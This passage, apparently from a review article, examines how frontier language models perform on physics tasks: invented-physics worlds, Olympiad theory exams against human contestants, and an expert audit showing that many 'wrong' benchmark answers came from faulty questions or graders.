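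Changing a physical law makes memorised solutions useless, or even harmful. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) used everyday language to describe imaginary worlds to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one, force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration, so an object stops as soon as nothing pushes it. Another follows Aristotle's account of motion, and a third, called Decay World, has unfamiliar laws in four areas of physics.

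Each model had to work out the rules from 10 to 12 observations, write them in usable form, and predict what would happen in new situations. It received only its own earlier text at each stage. Together, the three models succeeded in 6 of 15 trials in the force-and-velocity world, 6 of 15 in Aristotle's, and none of 15 in Decay World. In Decay World they almost always predicted the right direction of change but often calculated the wrong ratio, because they reverted to the equations of real physics.

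Zhang gives no results for students. Two language models did most of the judging, and Zhang found that their reliability varied from world to world, so the exact counts are uncertain. But older models showed smaller signs of the same pattern. In 2023, ChatGPT solved a horsepower-to-kilowatt conversion problem by using a remembered definition and ignoring the data in the question. In Donaldson and colleagues' tests, early models used the standard equations for converting between moving observers in relativity when the question required the inverse ones. The standard equations appear far more often in physics texts.

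The effect is less clear when the changes stay within real physics. In *PHYRD*, Zhang and colleagues set 63 problems that involve deriving published results and 43 that change an assumption in a published paper, so that some of its arguments no longer hold. Without tools, GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 68% of the first group and 74% of the second, while Qwen3.7-Max solved 52% and 19%. The two groups contain different problems, so these figures do not isolate the effect of changing an assumption. They do show that the strongest model handled both groups about equally well, and that a weaker model may do fairly well on published results but very badly once the assumptions change.

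Another common way to test whether a model understands a problem is to add irrelevant details. In one test from a 2024 study of school mathematics that Zhang describes, this lowered accuracy by more than 60 percentage points. *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems* (2025) notes that students also find extra information difficult. But a distraction can lose its effect if students or models learn to recognise it, for instance if sentences about humidity never matter. Few physics tests add irrelevant details, and the 2024 mathematics result is too old to predict how late-2026 models would do.

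### Second attempts, reviewers and tools

Wang and colleagues tried the simplest change, adding "step-by-step" to their prompt, and ChatGPT solved 14 of the 40 problems instead of 12. It solved three new problems but missed one it had solved before, because of a trigonometry error. In one of the three, a driver has to brake gently enough to keep a coffee cup on the car's roof. ChatGPT had first assumed a coefficient of friction of 1, but with the new prompt it chose a more realistic 0.6. A difference of two problems could easily be due to chance.

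Siddique, Alam and colleagues (2025), in *PhysicsEval*, ran a much larger comparison, with six models and 1,962 textbook problems. Each model solved every problem once, then had up to three kinds of help:

- In self-checking, the model looked for mistakes in its own solution and answered again.
- With one reviewer, another language model listed possible mistakes, and the first model used the list to try again.
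- With three reviewers, a fourth model removed criticisms that seemed wrong before passing on the list.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the solutions out of 100 for accuracy, logic, completeness and other qualities, so these averages are not percentages of correct answers:

| Difficulty | First solution | Self-checking | One reviewer | Three reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 89.0 | 90.0 | 90.8 | 91.8 |
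| Medium | 79.2 | 80.4 | 81.1 | 81.5 |
| Hard | 66.2 | 67.1 | 67.2 | 68.2 |

Even three reviewers added only 2 to 3 points on average. The average gain was largest on easy problems, although Siddique and colleagues write that the benefit grows with difficulty. On hard problems, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and QwQ-32B each gained about 7 points with three reviewers and o4-mini gained 2, while the other three models did slightly worse than on their first attempt. The study did not have models solve each problem twice without criticism for comparison, so some of the gains may come from the second attempt rather than the criticism.

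Self-checking lowered o4-mini's overall score from 85.9 to 84.6. The model's mathematical accuracy rose slightly, but its second solutions were less complete and less clear. Checking may therefore have helped a little for a student who only needs the final answer.

Models from 2026 still have trouble finding their own mistakes, at least in unfamiliar physics. At the end of Zhang's test of imaginary worlds, each model had to review its earlier work. In at least two-thirds of the trials that contained an error, the model reported that there was none. This review was harder than checking a textbook problem, because the models could not compare their results with physics they already knew.

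Tools help most with calculation. Zhang and colleagues gave five models the 43 *PHYRD* problems with changed assumptions again, this time with software for algebra and for looking up information. DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Max each fully solved nine more problems than before, Kimi K2.6 solved six more, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 32 to 34, and GLM-5.2 solved one fewer. The researchers then counted wrong answers to sub-questions, using only problems that a model had answered both times:

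| Main error | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 123 | 67 |
| Conceptual | 70 | 75 |
| Incomplete or unsupported | 74 | 50 |
| Derivation | 28 | 16 |

When the models had tools, calculation errors fell by almost half, but conceptual errors did not fall. Algebra software can correct a coefficient, but it cannot check whether a theorem still applies. The models also had different amounts of computing and interaction with and without tools, so the tools may not account for all of the improvement. Some of the changes were probably random too, since DeepSeek solved 13 problems with tools that it had missed without them, but missed 4 that it had previously solved.

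*PhysMent* (2026) let models run experiments in a physics simulator, which could help them avoid conceptual errors, and varied the number of rounds. More rounds steadily improved the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5, made little difference to GLM-5, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.5, and slightly lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. All the models did better on questions like "Which object moves faster?", which often need only one well-chosen experiment, than on calculations that need several. On the calculations, they sometimes applied the wrong formula to the simulator's readings or gave an intermediate result as the final answer.

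## Physics Olympiads: models against contestants

Physics Olympiads are competitions for school students who find ordinary exams easy. The problems require many linked steps, official mark schemes give credit for each step, and most organisers publish contestants' scores. Researchers can therefore rank models against contestants on problems that are hard for both.

### Papers, mark schemes and medal cut-offs

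The International Physics Olympiad (IPhO) has run since 1967. Each country sends up to five students, who sit a five-hour theoretical exam worth 30 marks and a five-hour experimental exam worth 20. The syllabus is close to first-year university physics. The three theory problems in July 2025 covered the rotation of galaxies, an old clock powered by changes in air pressure, and bubbles in champagne.

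The mark scheme divides these problems finely. In *Physics Supernova*, Qiu, Shi and colleagues (2025) count 205 scoring points in the 30 marks, an average of about 0.15 marks each. In one sub-problem, contestants read an orbital speed v and a distance r from a graph and calculate the mass at the centre of a galaxy from M = v²r/G, where G is the gravitational constant. The numerical answer earns only 0.1 marks, and the scheme accepts any value within 25% of the official one.

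The organisers award medals based on the total score out of 50. In 2025, 37 of the 406 contestants won gold. There is no official gold cut-off for theory alone, so researchers construct one. In *HIPHO*, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) use the lowest theory score of any gold medallist, which they put at 19.7. Qiu and colleagues put it at 19.4.

This is a lenient cut-off, because a gold medallist with a weak theory score must have done well in the experimental exam. If the organisers had ranked contestants by theory alone, the 37th would have had 20.8. The lowest theory score of any bronze medallist in 2024 was only 3.6 out of 30, so the open-weight model GLM-4.5V counts as a bronze medallist with 4.4.

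### The German Physics Olympiad

The German Physics Olympiad selects the country's team for the International Physics Olympiad (IPhO) in four stages. Tschisgale and colleagues (2025) chose six mechanics problems, all almost entirely text, from the 105 set for the 2022 to 2024 competitions. GPT-4o attempted each problem 20 times under each of four prompts, and the reasoning model o1-preview 20 times under one prompt.

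To compare whole exams, the researchers picked one solution to each problem at random, added up the marks, and repeated this 100,000 times. They did the same with participants' marks. On average, o1-preview scored highest, followed by GPT-4o and then the participants. The researchers measured the gaps with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. Compared with participants, d was 2.28 for o1-preview and between 0.87 and 1.25 for GPT-4o, depending on the prompt. For bell-shaped distributions like these, a d of 2.28 means that a random o1-preview exam would beat a random participant exam about 95% of the time. At a d of 0.87, a random GPT-4o exam would beat one about 73% of the time.

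The real gaps were probably smaller. The problems came from different years and stages, so no participant sat this exam, and the random draw combined answers from different students. A student who does well on one problem tends to do well on others, so real totals would be more spread out, which would lower d. Significance tests on these totals also mean little, because almost any difference is significant with 100,000 simulated exams.

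Tests on the individual problems use real marks and are more informative. The table shows p-values for the comparison with participants. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups were really the same. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Problem | Stage | GPT-4o (four prompts) | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helicopter on Mars | 1 | 0.48–0.88 | 0.03 |
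| Capsizing iceberg | 1 | 0.13–0.47 | below 0.01 |
| Fall on an exoplanet | 2 | below 0.01–0.04 | below 0.01 |
| Rocket launches and satellites | 2 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Insect hunting | 3 | 0.04–0.10 | 0.37 |
| Sled pulling | 4 | below 0.01–0.02 | below 0.01 |

GPT-4o had no clear advantage over the students on the helicopter, iceberg and insect problems, and o1-preview had none on the insect problem. On the helicopter problem, GPT-4o usually calculated the gravity on Mars correctly but then left it out, sometimes by assuming that the helicopter weighed the same on Mars as on Earth. The o1-preview model got 9 out of 10 on each of its 20 attempts. It lost the last mark because it assumed a formula for the mass of gas that the rotor pushes down each second instead of deriving it. Some students got full marks on this problem, but neither model did.

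The insect problem involves a double Doppler shift, the change in a wave's frequency when its source and receiver move. Some of o1-preview's lowest-scoring solutions had the right final answer but relied on an approximation without deriving it, and the mark scheme gives most of the marks for the derivation.

Participants worked under different conditions. The first stage is homework, while later stages are timed exams. The rocket problem came near the end of its exam, when some students may have been short of time. The models may also have seen some of the solutions, since those to four of the six problems were public before the models' training data ended in October 2023. The solutions to the insect and sled problems were not, yet both models clearly beat participants on the sled problem, so memorised solutions cannot explain the whole result.

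### Thirteen Olympiads in HiPhO

Yu and colleagues compared 30 models with contestants in 13 exams from seven competitions held in 2024 and 2025, leaving out experiments and any question that required a drawing. Each model tried each problem eight times, and its exam score is the sum of its average marks for each problem.

Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the solutions, using official mark schemes for the seven exams that had them. It scored the final answer and the steps separately, and the higher score counted. Under this rule, o1-preview would have earned full marks for the Doppler answers it gave without derivation. A human expert also marked two models' IPhO 2024 papers. The expert's totals were within 0.4 marks of Gemini's, although the expert and Gemini differed by 1.6 marks on one part.

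The table shows six of the 13 exams.

| Exam | Maximum for contestants | Gold cut-off | Best model | Best contestant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPhO 2025 | 30 | 19.7 | 22.7 | 29.2 |
| IPhO 2024 | 30 | 20.8 | 25.9 | 29.4 |
| Asian Olympiad 2025 | 30 | 23.3 | 27.9 | 30.0 |
| European Olympiad 2025 | 30 | 16.5 | 14.9 | 27.0 |
| Nordic-Baltic Olympiad 2025 | 72 | 28.6 | 34.1 | 53.2 |
| Pearl River Delta mechanics test 2024 | 100 | 51.0 | 79.0 | 51.0 |

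Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking each reached the gold cut-off in 12 exams, GPT-5 and o3 in 11, and Grok 4 in 10. The weakest of the closed reasoning models, o4-mini on its high setting, reached it in six. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, two open-weight models that cannot read images, each reached it in eight. No model reached gold in the 2025 European Olympiad.

The medals do not mean the same thing in every competition. The Nordic-Baltic Olympiad combines theory and experiments in one paper, so models could earn at most 43.5 of the 72 marks in 2025, but the medal cut-offs were based on contestants' total marks. The American F=MA contest awards no medals, so Yu and colleagues used the score needed to qualify for the next round as the gold cut-off. A model beat the best listed contestant in only three of the 13 exams, all of them Pearl River Delta competitions, whose website lists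 only contestants from Hong Kong.

How a model compares with contestants depends just as much on how strong they are. GPT-4o outscored the German participants on average, but it got only 10.2 marks on the IPhO 2025 theory exam, about half the gold cut-off.

Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 86% of the marks on text-only problems and 67% on those that required data from a figure. Its weakest subject was optics, at 55%. It earned at least 79% in each of the other four subjects.

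### IPhO 2025 theory as a common yardstick

Several teams have tested models on the same 2025 theory exam. In the table, "program" means that a language model did the marking.

| System | Year of result | Marks out of 30 | Marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 21.4 | human experts |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 22.7 | program |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 22.3 | program |
| Physics Supernova (agent) | 2025 | 23.5 | human experts |
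| P1-VL | 2026 | 21.0 | program |
| P1-VL as an agent | 2026 | 22.1 | program |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 2026 | 26.3 | program |
| Agent on Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 30.0 | human |
| *Median gold medallist* | 2025 | 22.8 | official |
| *Best contestant* | 2025 | 29.2 | official |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 22.7, the highest of any model in Yu and colleagues' test, but 21 of the 37 gold medallists scored higher. Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking reached the gold cut-off with 20.2, but that score would not have put it in the top 37 on theory alone.

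Physics Supernova, an agent that Qiu and colleagues built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, plans its own work and has two main tools. One sends high-resolution figures to a separate model that takes measurements, and the other checks finished solutions for errors. Human experts, including former Olympiad medallists, marked five runs against the official scheme. The average score of 23.5 would have placed 14th among the 406 contestants on theory, while Gemini 2.5 Pro alone would have placed 30th.

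Removing the reviewing tool lowered the average to 22.4, and removing the measuring tool lowered it to 22.8. The second drop is about as large as the normal variation between runs, so five runs are not enough to be sure of it. The measuring tool helped on a graph in the galaxy problem, where it cut the average reading error from 0.015 to 0.004 megahertz. The agent's biggest lead over strong contestants was on the clock problem, the hardest of the three. The agent averaged 6.1 out of 10, while a contestant needed about 5 to be in the top tenth.

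In *P1-VL*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an open-weight model for such problems. They started from Qwen3-VL, which can read images, and used reinforcement learning on 8,033 problems, about half of them from Olympiads up to 2023. The reward was the share of a problem's answers that the model got right. They left out problems that a smaller model already solved more than 70% of the time, and raised the difficulty as training went on.

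The largest P1-VL model won 12 golds and a silver on the HiPhO exams, behind only Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. But on IPhO 2025 it scored slightly below its text-only predecessor, P1, which got 21.2 without seeing any figures. Yichen Huang, who built the agent with the perfect score, suspects that P1-VL misread the figures and that this hurt its score more than not seeing them would have. Huang also lists a score of 84%, or 25.2 marks, from Luo and colleagues' paper but doesn't name the model. It is probably Gemini 3 Pro, which ranked first in that paper.

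### The agent with a perfect theory score

In March 2026, Huang reported in *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* that an agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview earned all 30 marks in each of five runs. The agent solves the sub-problems in order, with access to its earlier answers. On the clock problem, the model writes four independent solutions to each sub-problem. It then reviews them in pairs, writes a corrected solution from each pair, and combines those two into a final answer.

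On the other two problems, the agent starts from fewer solutions but can measure figures. If a solution depends on a measurement, the model takes it three times, often by writing a short program that finds objects in the image, and uses the middle value so that one bad reading does no harm.

Comparing solutions corrected mistakes that the model made quite often. In one part of the clock problem, the tension on a mass grows as the mass moves away from the centre, and pulls it further out. In 5 of 20 first attempts, the model added a minus sign, which made the force pull the mass back like a spring. In the next sub-problem, the model had the correct formula to work from, but in 5 of 20 attempts it again added a minus sign while copying it. Huang suggests that the training data contained too many spring-like forces.

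A model that fails a quarter of the time at each of these two sub-problems would get both right in about 56% of single attempts. If attempts are independent and the comparison always picks a correct solution when there is one, generating two solutions per sub-problem would raise the success rate to 88%, and four would raise it to 99%. The 88% figure is close to Huang's estimate that a version with two solutions would get full marks on the clock problem about 90% of the time.

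Huang marked the solutions by hand and mentions no independent marker. Some of the marking was generous. The agent could describe a graph in words where contestants had to draw it, and Huang did not deduct marks for small gaps in a derivation. One sub-problem asks for orbital speed at every distance, and the official scheme gives 0.1 marks each for the behaviour at very small and very large distances. Huang gave full marks to solutions that left these out, because the question does not require them. The agent would still be ahead of the best contestant without those 0.2 marks.

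The agent also worked from a corrected exam. Huang had used Gemini 3.1 Pro to check the exam and its official solutions, and confirmed two errors in the exam and one in the solutions. One of the exam errors was a graph that showed frequency shifts with the wrong sign, and contestants had to work with that graph.

The most important doubt is contamination, because Google released the model on 19 February 2026, after contestants sat the exam on 21 July 2025. Google gives January 2025 as the model's knowledge cut-off, but as Huang explains, this date probably applies only to the first stage of training, and later stages can include newer material. The sign errors suggest that the model was not just reproducing the official solution, though it could still have learned from it. The same doubt applies to Gemini 3 Deep Think's 26.3. Huang considers Physics Supernova the only test on this exam that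 was marked by humans and free of contamination.

### PhysElite and its much lower scores

*PhysElite* (2026) seems to contradict these results. On its 11,586 Olympiad-level problems, Grok 4.2 answered 33.7% correctly and Claude Opus 4.6 answered 28.1%, while the human baseline was 48.5%. GPT-5.2 scored 24.0% and Gemini 3 Pro 21.8%, although they were the top two models on the HiPhO exams.

One cause of the low scores is the marking. A PhysElite answer counts as correct only if every part is right, while the IPhO gives marks for many small steps. When human experts marked Gemini 2.5 Pro on the three IPhO problems, it averaged 8.5, 5.3 and 7.7 out of 10. It never got full marks on any of them, so under PhysElite's rule its total would have been zero instead of 21.4.

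The same rule applied to the students, so it cannot explain their lead over the models. Part of that lead comes from how the researchers calculated the human baseline. Two or three students answered each problem, and only the best score counted, whereas each model's score is an average over its English and Chinese answers. If two students each had an independent 28% chance of solving a problem, at least one would solve it about 48% of the time. With three students, 20% each would be enough. Students tend to succeed on the same problems, so their real average was probably higher than these figures, but it could still be below Grok 4.2's 33.7%.

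The students were also specialists who had won first prizes and had trained for Olympiads for a long time. The problems came from textbooks, past papers and handouts that similar students had used. Some of the students' answers came from records of earlier training, and the paper does not describe the conditions under which they produced those. For the other answers, they had 45 minutes per problem, a calculator and no books, and they skipped any problem they had seen before. Each student answered about 2,000 problems on average, which would take 1,500 hours at the time limit, so many answers presumably came from the training records.

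In the main test, the models had no tools, and Claude Opus 4.6 ran without its extended thinking mode. In a separate test on 400 problems, with extra numerical ones, a Python interpreter raised Claude's score by 15 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 3.5.

Some problems may not be answerable as given. The paper's sample thermodynamics problem is a laboratory task: build a spectrometer from a CD-ROM, take measurements and find the temperature of a bulb's filament (about 2,940 K in the reference answer). Unless the pictures supply the readings, neither a model nor a student could work out the temperature.

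Another sample problem is to find the sideways force of a laser beam on a small prism. The reference formula has the wrong units because it multiplies hwI₀/c, which is already a force, by a distance. The correct formula has an extra factor of 1/(2h). The researchers report no errors in the solution steps of 800 problems they checked.

GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro graded the answers, and all three were also being tested. Human experts checked 800 of the step scores, and the average error was between 6 and 13 points out of 100, depending on the subject.

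Familiarity with the problems may explain part of the conflict with HiPhO. Most models did worse on medium problems than on hard ones, while the students' scores fell steadily with difficulty. The researchers suggest the reason is that developers train models more on official competition problems, which resemble the hard set, than on everyday practice material. But OpenAI's o3-mini, a text-only model from early 2025, scored 26.2% without seeing any diagrams, ahead of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which did see them. The researchers don't explain this result.

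### Credit for steps in PhysElite

Every model in *PhysElite* scored higher on individual steps than on final answers, and so did the students.

| | Final answers (%) | Steps (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 48.5 | 65.2 |
| Grok 4.2 | 33.7 | 47.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.0 | 42.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.8 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 25.0 |

The ranking depends on the measure, with Claude ahead of Grok on steps but behind on answers.

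In one problem, a glass plate has a thin transparent film on it, and a graph shows how much light gets through at each frequency. The peaks are evenly spaced, and the thickness of the film is

d = c/(2nΔν)

where c is the speed of light, n the film's refractive index and Δν the spacing between peaks. Claude Opus 4.6 derived this correctly but read the spacing as 10 terahertz, when it was about 2.35. It therefore got 11.5 micrometres where the reference answer is about 50. Its steps earned 70% of the credit, and its answer earned nothing.

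Claude made most of its errors before reaching the algebra. In a sample of 100 wrong answers, 31 involved a misunderstanding of the physical situation, 25 a misapplied law, and 8 a misread figure or shape. Another 18 involved algebra mistakes, and 6 involved purely numerical ones.

### Experiments, time and training

No model took the experimental exam, which carries 40% of the marks at the IPhO, so even a perfect theory score would give a model only 30 of the 50 marks that decide the medals. Qiu and colleagues suggest testing models on simulated experiments, which the European Olympiad used in 2020 and 2021 and the Asian Olympiad in 2021. A simulation still requires the solver to design an experiment and analyse the data, but not to handle physical equipment.

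Contestants have five hours for three theory problems, or about 100 minutes each. None of the model tests on the 2025 exam reports a comparable limit. An agent can also write several solutions to the same sub-problem and compare them, which few contestants would have time to do. Time pressure therefore accounts for some of the marks that contestants lose but none of those that models lose.

The contestants are a highly selected group. An American student has to do well in the F=MA contest, which more than 5,000 people enter, and then in the national Olympiad to compete for one of five places on the IPhO team. A model that finishes below every IPhO medallist could still beat nearly all physics students of the same age, so how impressive its rank looks depends largely on whom it is compared with. Models and contestants can train in similar ways. Contestants prepare with past papers, and Luo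 and colleagues trained P1-VL on 4,126 Olympiad problems.

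## Expert re-grading: how many wrong answers were wrong

In September 2026, a team led from Yale University published an audit of six physics benchmarks and found that very few of the answers marked wrong were due to mistakes by the model. Benchmark questions usually get much less scrutiny than Olympiad questions, and even the 2025 Physics Olympiad, which more than 400 contestants took, had at least three errors in its exam and official solutions.

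OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32% on CritPt, a benchmark of research-level problems, and 47% on HLE-Physics, the physics part of a large expert-written test called Humanity's Last Exam. Physicists who used the models in their own research reported strong abilities, and Sous and the other auditors wanted to know why the scores disagreed. The low scores had seemed believable because a model could calculate very well and still be poor at deciding which calculation is worth doing, which Sous (2026) points out in *Is Physics Dead?* is often the hardest part of physics. Robert Laughlin, for example, explained the fractional quantum Hall effect in 1983 by guessing a formula for a huge number of interacting electrons, which no computer could have worked out directly.

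### Three kinds of error

Three of the benchmarks, UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, draw mainly on existing exercises and exams. Experts wrote new questions for the other three: HLE-Physics, CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, which has 50 questions on condensed matter theory. Ansari and colleagues audited only text questions with a definite final answer. Faculty members and graduate researchers sorted the cases into grader errors, benchmark errors and model errors.

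A grader error occurs when the grader rejects a correct answer. In one PHYBench problem, a rope holds together three touching balls on a smooth surface, and a fourth ball rests in the hollow on top of them. Each ball has weight P. The top ball pushes each lower ball outwards with a horizontal force of P/(3√2). The rope pulls on each lower ball in two directions 60 degrees apart, so its tension is P/(3√6). GPT-5.6 Sol gave this answer, which equals the reference solution of √6P/18, or about 0.136P. PHYBench's grading program normally gives partial credit for a nearly correct formula, but it gave this answer zero.

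A benchmark error is a fault in the question or the reference solution. One CritPt challenge is to find, to three decimal places, the lowest energy of the Kitaev honeycomb model, a grid of quantum spins that interact with their neighbours. The question sets the interaction strength to 1 but omits the formula for the energy, so it doesn't specify which of two common conventions for spin values to use. The values in one convention are twice as large as in the other, and each interaction multiplies two spins, so the resulting energies differ by a factor of four. An auditor fixed the question by adding the formula.

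A wrong answer counts as a model error only if the question is sound and the reference solution is correct. GPT-5.6 Sol made such an error on an HLE-Physics problem about a projectile that explodes in flight. In all four attempts, it used the rule that the fragments' centre of mass continues along the original path. The rule holds while all the fragments are in the air, but they can land at different times, so it may not apply to their landing points.

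For example, suppose a shell moving horizontally at 10 m/s bursts 20 m above the ground, and the explosion sends one half down and the other up, each at 15 m/s. With gravity at 10 m/s², the halves land after 1 and 4 seconds, 10 m and 40 m away. Their midpoint is at 25 m, but the unexploded shell would have landed at 20 m.

### The 250 rejected answers

To save time, the experts reviewed only rejected answers on four of the benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol had up to five attempts at each question on HLE-Physics and PHYBench, and one attempt on the other two. The experts skipped any question where the original grader had accepted at least one attempt.

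| Benchmark | Questions | Rejected | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 502 | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

Fewer than 5% of the rejections were model errors. Grader errors were most common on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, where programs with fixed rules mark the answers. On PRISM-Physics, a four-part answer about a diver slowing down in water got zero, although every part agreed with the reference solution apart from trivial differences such as bx/m in place of (b/m)x. UGPhysics had only three grader errors, probably partly because the auditors had replaced GPT-4o as grader with a stronger model.

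Some of the benchmark errors were easy to spot. One HLE-Physics question asks for the ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ. Neither quantity can be negative, so the ratio cannot be either, but the reference solution is −√2. The model's answer, 2 − √2, is correct. A PRISM-Physics question asks how long an electron takes to reach a detector. It lists three options but gives no speed, distance or timing. The reference solution is 33 nanoseconds. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly replied that the information was insufficient, but got no credit.

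These proportions apply to a strong model from 2026 and do not carry over to older ones. In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 questions, 10 are so faulty that a correct answer never gets credit. A model that solves half of the sound questions fails the other 45 and all 10 faulty ones, so faults account for 18% of its failures. If a later model solves 98% of the sound questions, faults account for about 85%. The audit gives little reason to think that GPT-4o's low scores in 2024 and 2025 were mostly due to faulty questions.

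### Scores before and after correction

Ansari and colleagues dropped the faulty questions from these four benchmarks and ran the models again with a language model as grader. For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, experts instead reviewed every selected question, whether or not the model had answered it correctly, and repaired the faulty ones where they could.

Experts found faults in 30 of the 50 CMT-Benchmark questions, repaired 29 and dropped one. In one repaired question, the solver has to pick the true statements about a system of quantum spins. The reference solution was (a) and (c), while GPT-5.6 Sol chose (a) and (b). According to statement (c), the correlation between two spins falls to zero as they get farther apart. But a magnetic field makes all the spins lean the same way on average, so the correlation settles at a fixed nonzero value. The expert reworded (c) to exclude this shared lean,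 added several missing assumptions, and changed the reference solution to (a), (b) and (c). The model chose the same three when given the new version.

The table shows GPT-5.6 Sol's mean@4, except for the original CritPt score, which is a mean@5. The last column is a worst case, in which every question that the team dropped or did not review counts as a failure.

| Benchmark | Questions before → after | Before (%) | After (%) | Worst case (%) |
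|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5 | 90.2 | 78.5 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0 | 94.6 | 70.0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0 | 92.1 | 75.5 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3 | 78.7 | 45.2 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3 | 87.5 | 67.5 |

The faulty marking also distorted comparisons between models. On PHYBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro originally scored 46.5%, 20 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. After correction, both scored about 90%, so Gemini's lead probably came from how the two models wrote their formulas.

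On the expert-written benchmarks, correction raised every model's score, but not all of them came near the top. The open-weight Qwen3.8-27B, working without tools, rose from 5.4% to 28.2% on CritPt and from 24.3% to 38.8% on HLE-Physics. On CritPt, it trailed GPT-5.6 Sol by 27 points before correction and 59 points after, so the corrected benchmark separates strong models from weaker ones better than the original did.

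### CritPt before any repairs

The largest change on an expert-written benchmark was on CritPt, and faulty questions account for only a small part of it. Zhu, Young and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* to test whether models could reason through problems like those in physics research. According to Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, more than 50 physicists at over 30 institutions wrote its 71 challenges, which they modelled on a junior researcher's first projects. The challenges break down into about 190 smaller tasks. All the challenges were previously unpublished, to avoid testing models on problems they had seen in training.

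For the same reason, the benchmark's reference solutions are private. Testers send answers to a server and get back only a total score, which makes grader errors very hard for outsiders to find.

The Yale auditors therefore had to solve the challenges themselves. They had experts for 56 of the 70 challenges that testers normally use. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on those 56 when marked against the auditors' solutions, before any repairs to the questions. The auditors found 21 faulty challenges, repaired 19 and dropped two, and the score rose only to 87.5%.

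The 50-point difference between 32.3% and 82.6% could come from the choice of challenges, the tools the model had, or the marking. The choice of challenges can explain only part of it, because GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored 66% on the full set even if it had failed all 14 challenges the auditors left out.

Tools probably contributed. The original score came from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which ran the model without tools (*CritPt Benchmark*), while the Yale team ran GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex software, where it could use them. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a cleaner comparison because it had no tools in either test. Its score rose from 17.7% to 54.6% after the repairs. Even if it had failed all 16 challenges outside the corrected set, it would have scored 42% on the original 70. Marking and repairs together must therefore account for much of Gemini's rise, unless its results varied enormously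 between runs.

Ansari and colleagues attribute most of GPT-5.6 Sol's difference to the evaluation rather than the questions, citing the grader errors on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics. They are probably right, but they could not check this answer by answer, and they do not separate the effect of tools from the effect of marking.

### Anthropic's corrections and CritPt v2

Anthropic had also hired or consulted experts to correct CritPt. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 appeared on 1 September, shortly before the Yale audit. According to Ansari and colleagues, the experts corrected 31 problem statements, and Fable 5.1 averaged 88.4% over 16 attempts per question on the resulting CritPt-Corrected. The figure calls for some caution because Anthropic was testing its own model on an internal question set, but it is close to the 87.5% that the Yale team obtained for a competitor's model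 with different repairs and a different grader.

CritPt's developers and other physicists then revised the benchmark's 70 challenges for CritPt v2, correcting errors and typos and adding missing information. Artificial Analysis runs each challenge five times, with up to 50 rounds of work in an offline Python environment, and the developers' server still grades the answers. A model gets zero if it runs out of rounds or if a safety filter blocks its answer, so a few failures may be unrelated to physics.

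When v2 came out, seven leading models solved 30 of the 70 challenges in all five attempts. Artificial Analysis (2026) left those 30 out of its main ranking and in October reported results on the other 40. GPT-6 Astra scored 72%, GPT-6.1 Sol 69% and Claude Opus 5.5 61%. If GPT-6 Astra also solved the 30 easier challenges every time, it would score 84% on all 70. The October figures are provisional because in November the authors supplied a more reliable grader and Artificial Analysis re-marked every model.

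Artificial Analysis still lists the original version of CritPt separately, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads that ranking with 35.7%. A reader who saw only that ranking would conclude that the best models of late 2026 fail nearly two-thirds of these problems.

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which created Humanity's Last Exam, have similarly revised it, cutting it to 1,000 refined questions under the name HLE-Diamond. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% and GPT-6 Astra 64% in October 2026, without tools and across all subjects. Both got 78% of the reasoning questions right, but Claude got only 58% of the knowledge questions and GPT-6 Astra 50%. This reverses the pattern of 2023, when chatbots were better at recall than at reasoning. However, the knowledge questions require far more specialised facts than the formula for current through an inductor, so the result does not mean that models have become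 worse at ordinary recall.

Mathematics has had the same problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark that expert mathematicians had written and checked.

### How far the audit's weaknesses could move the result

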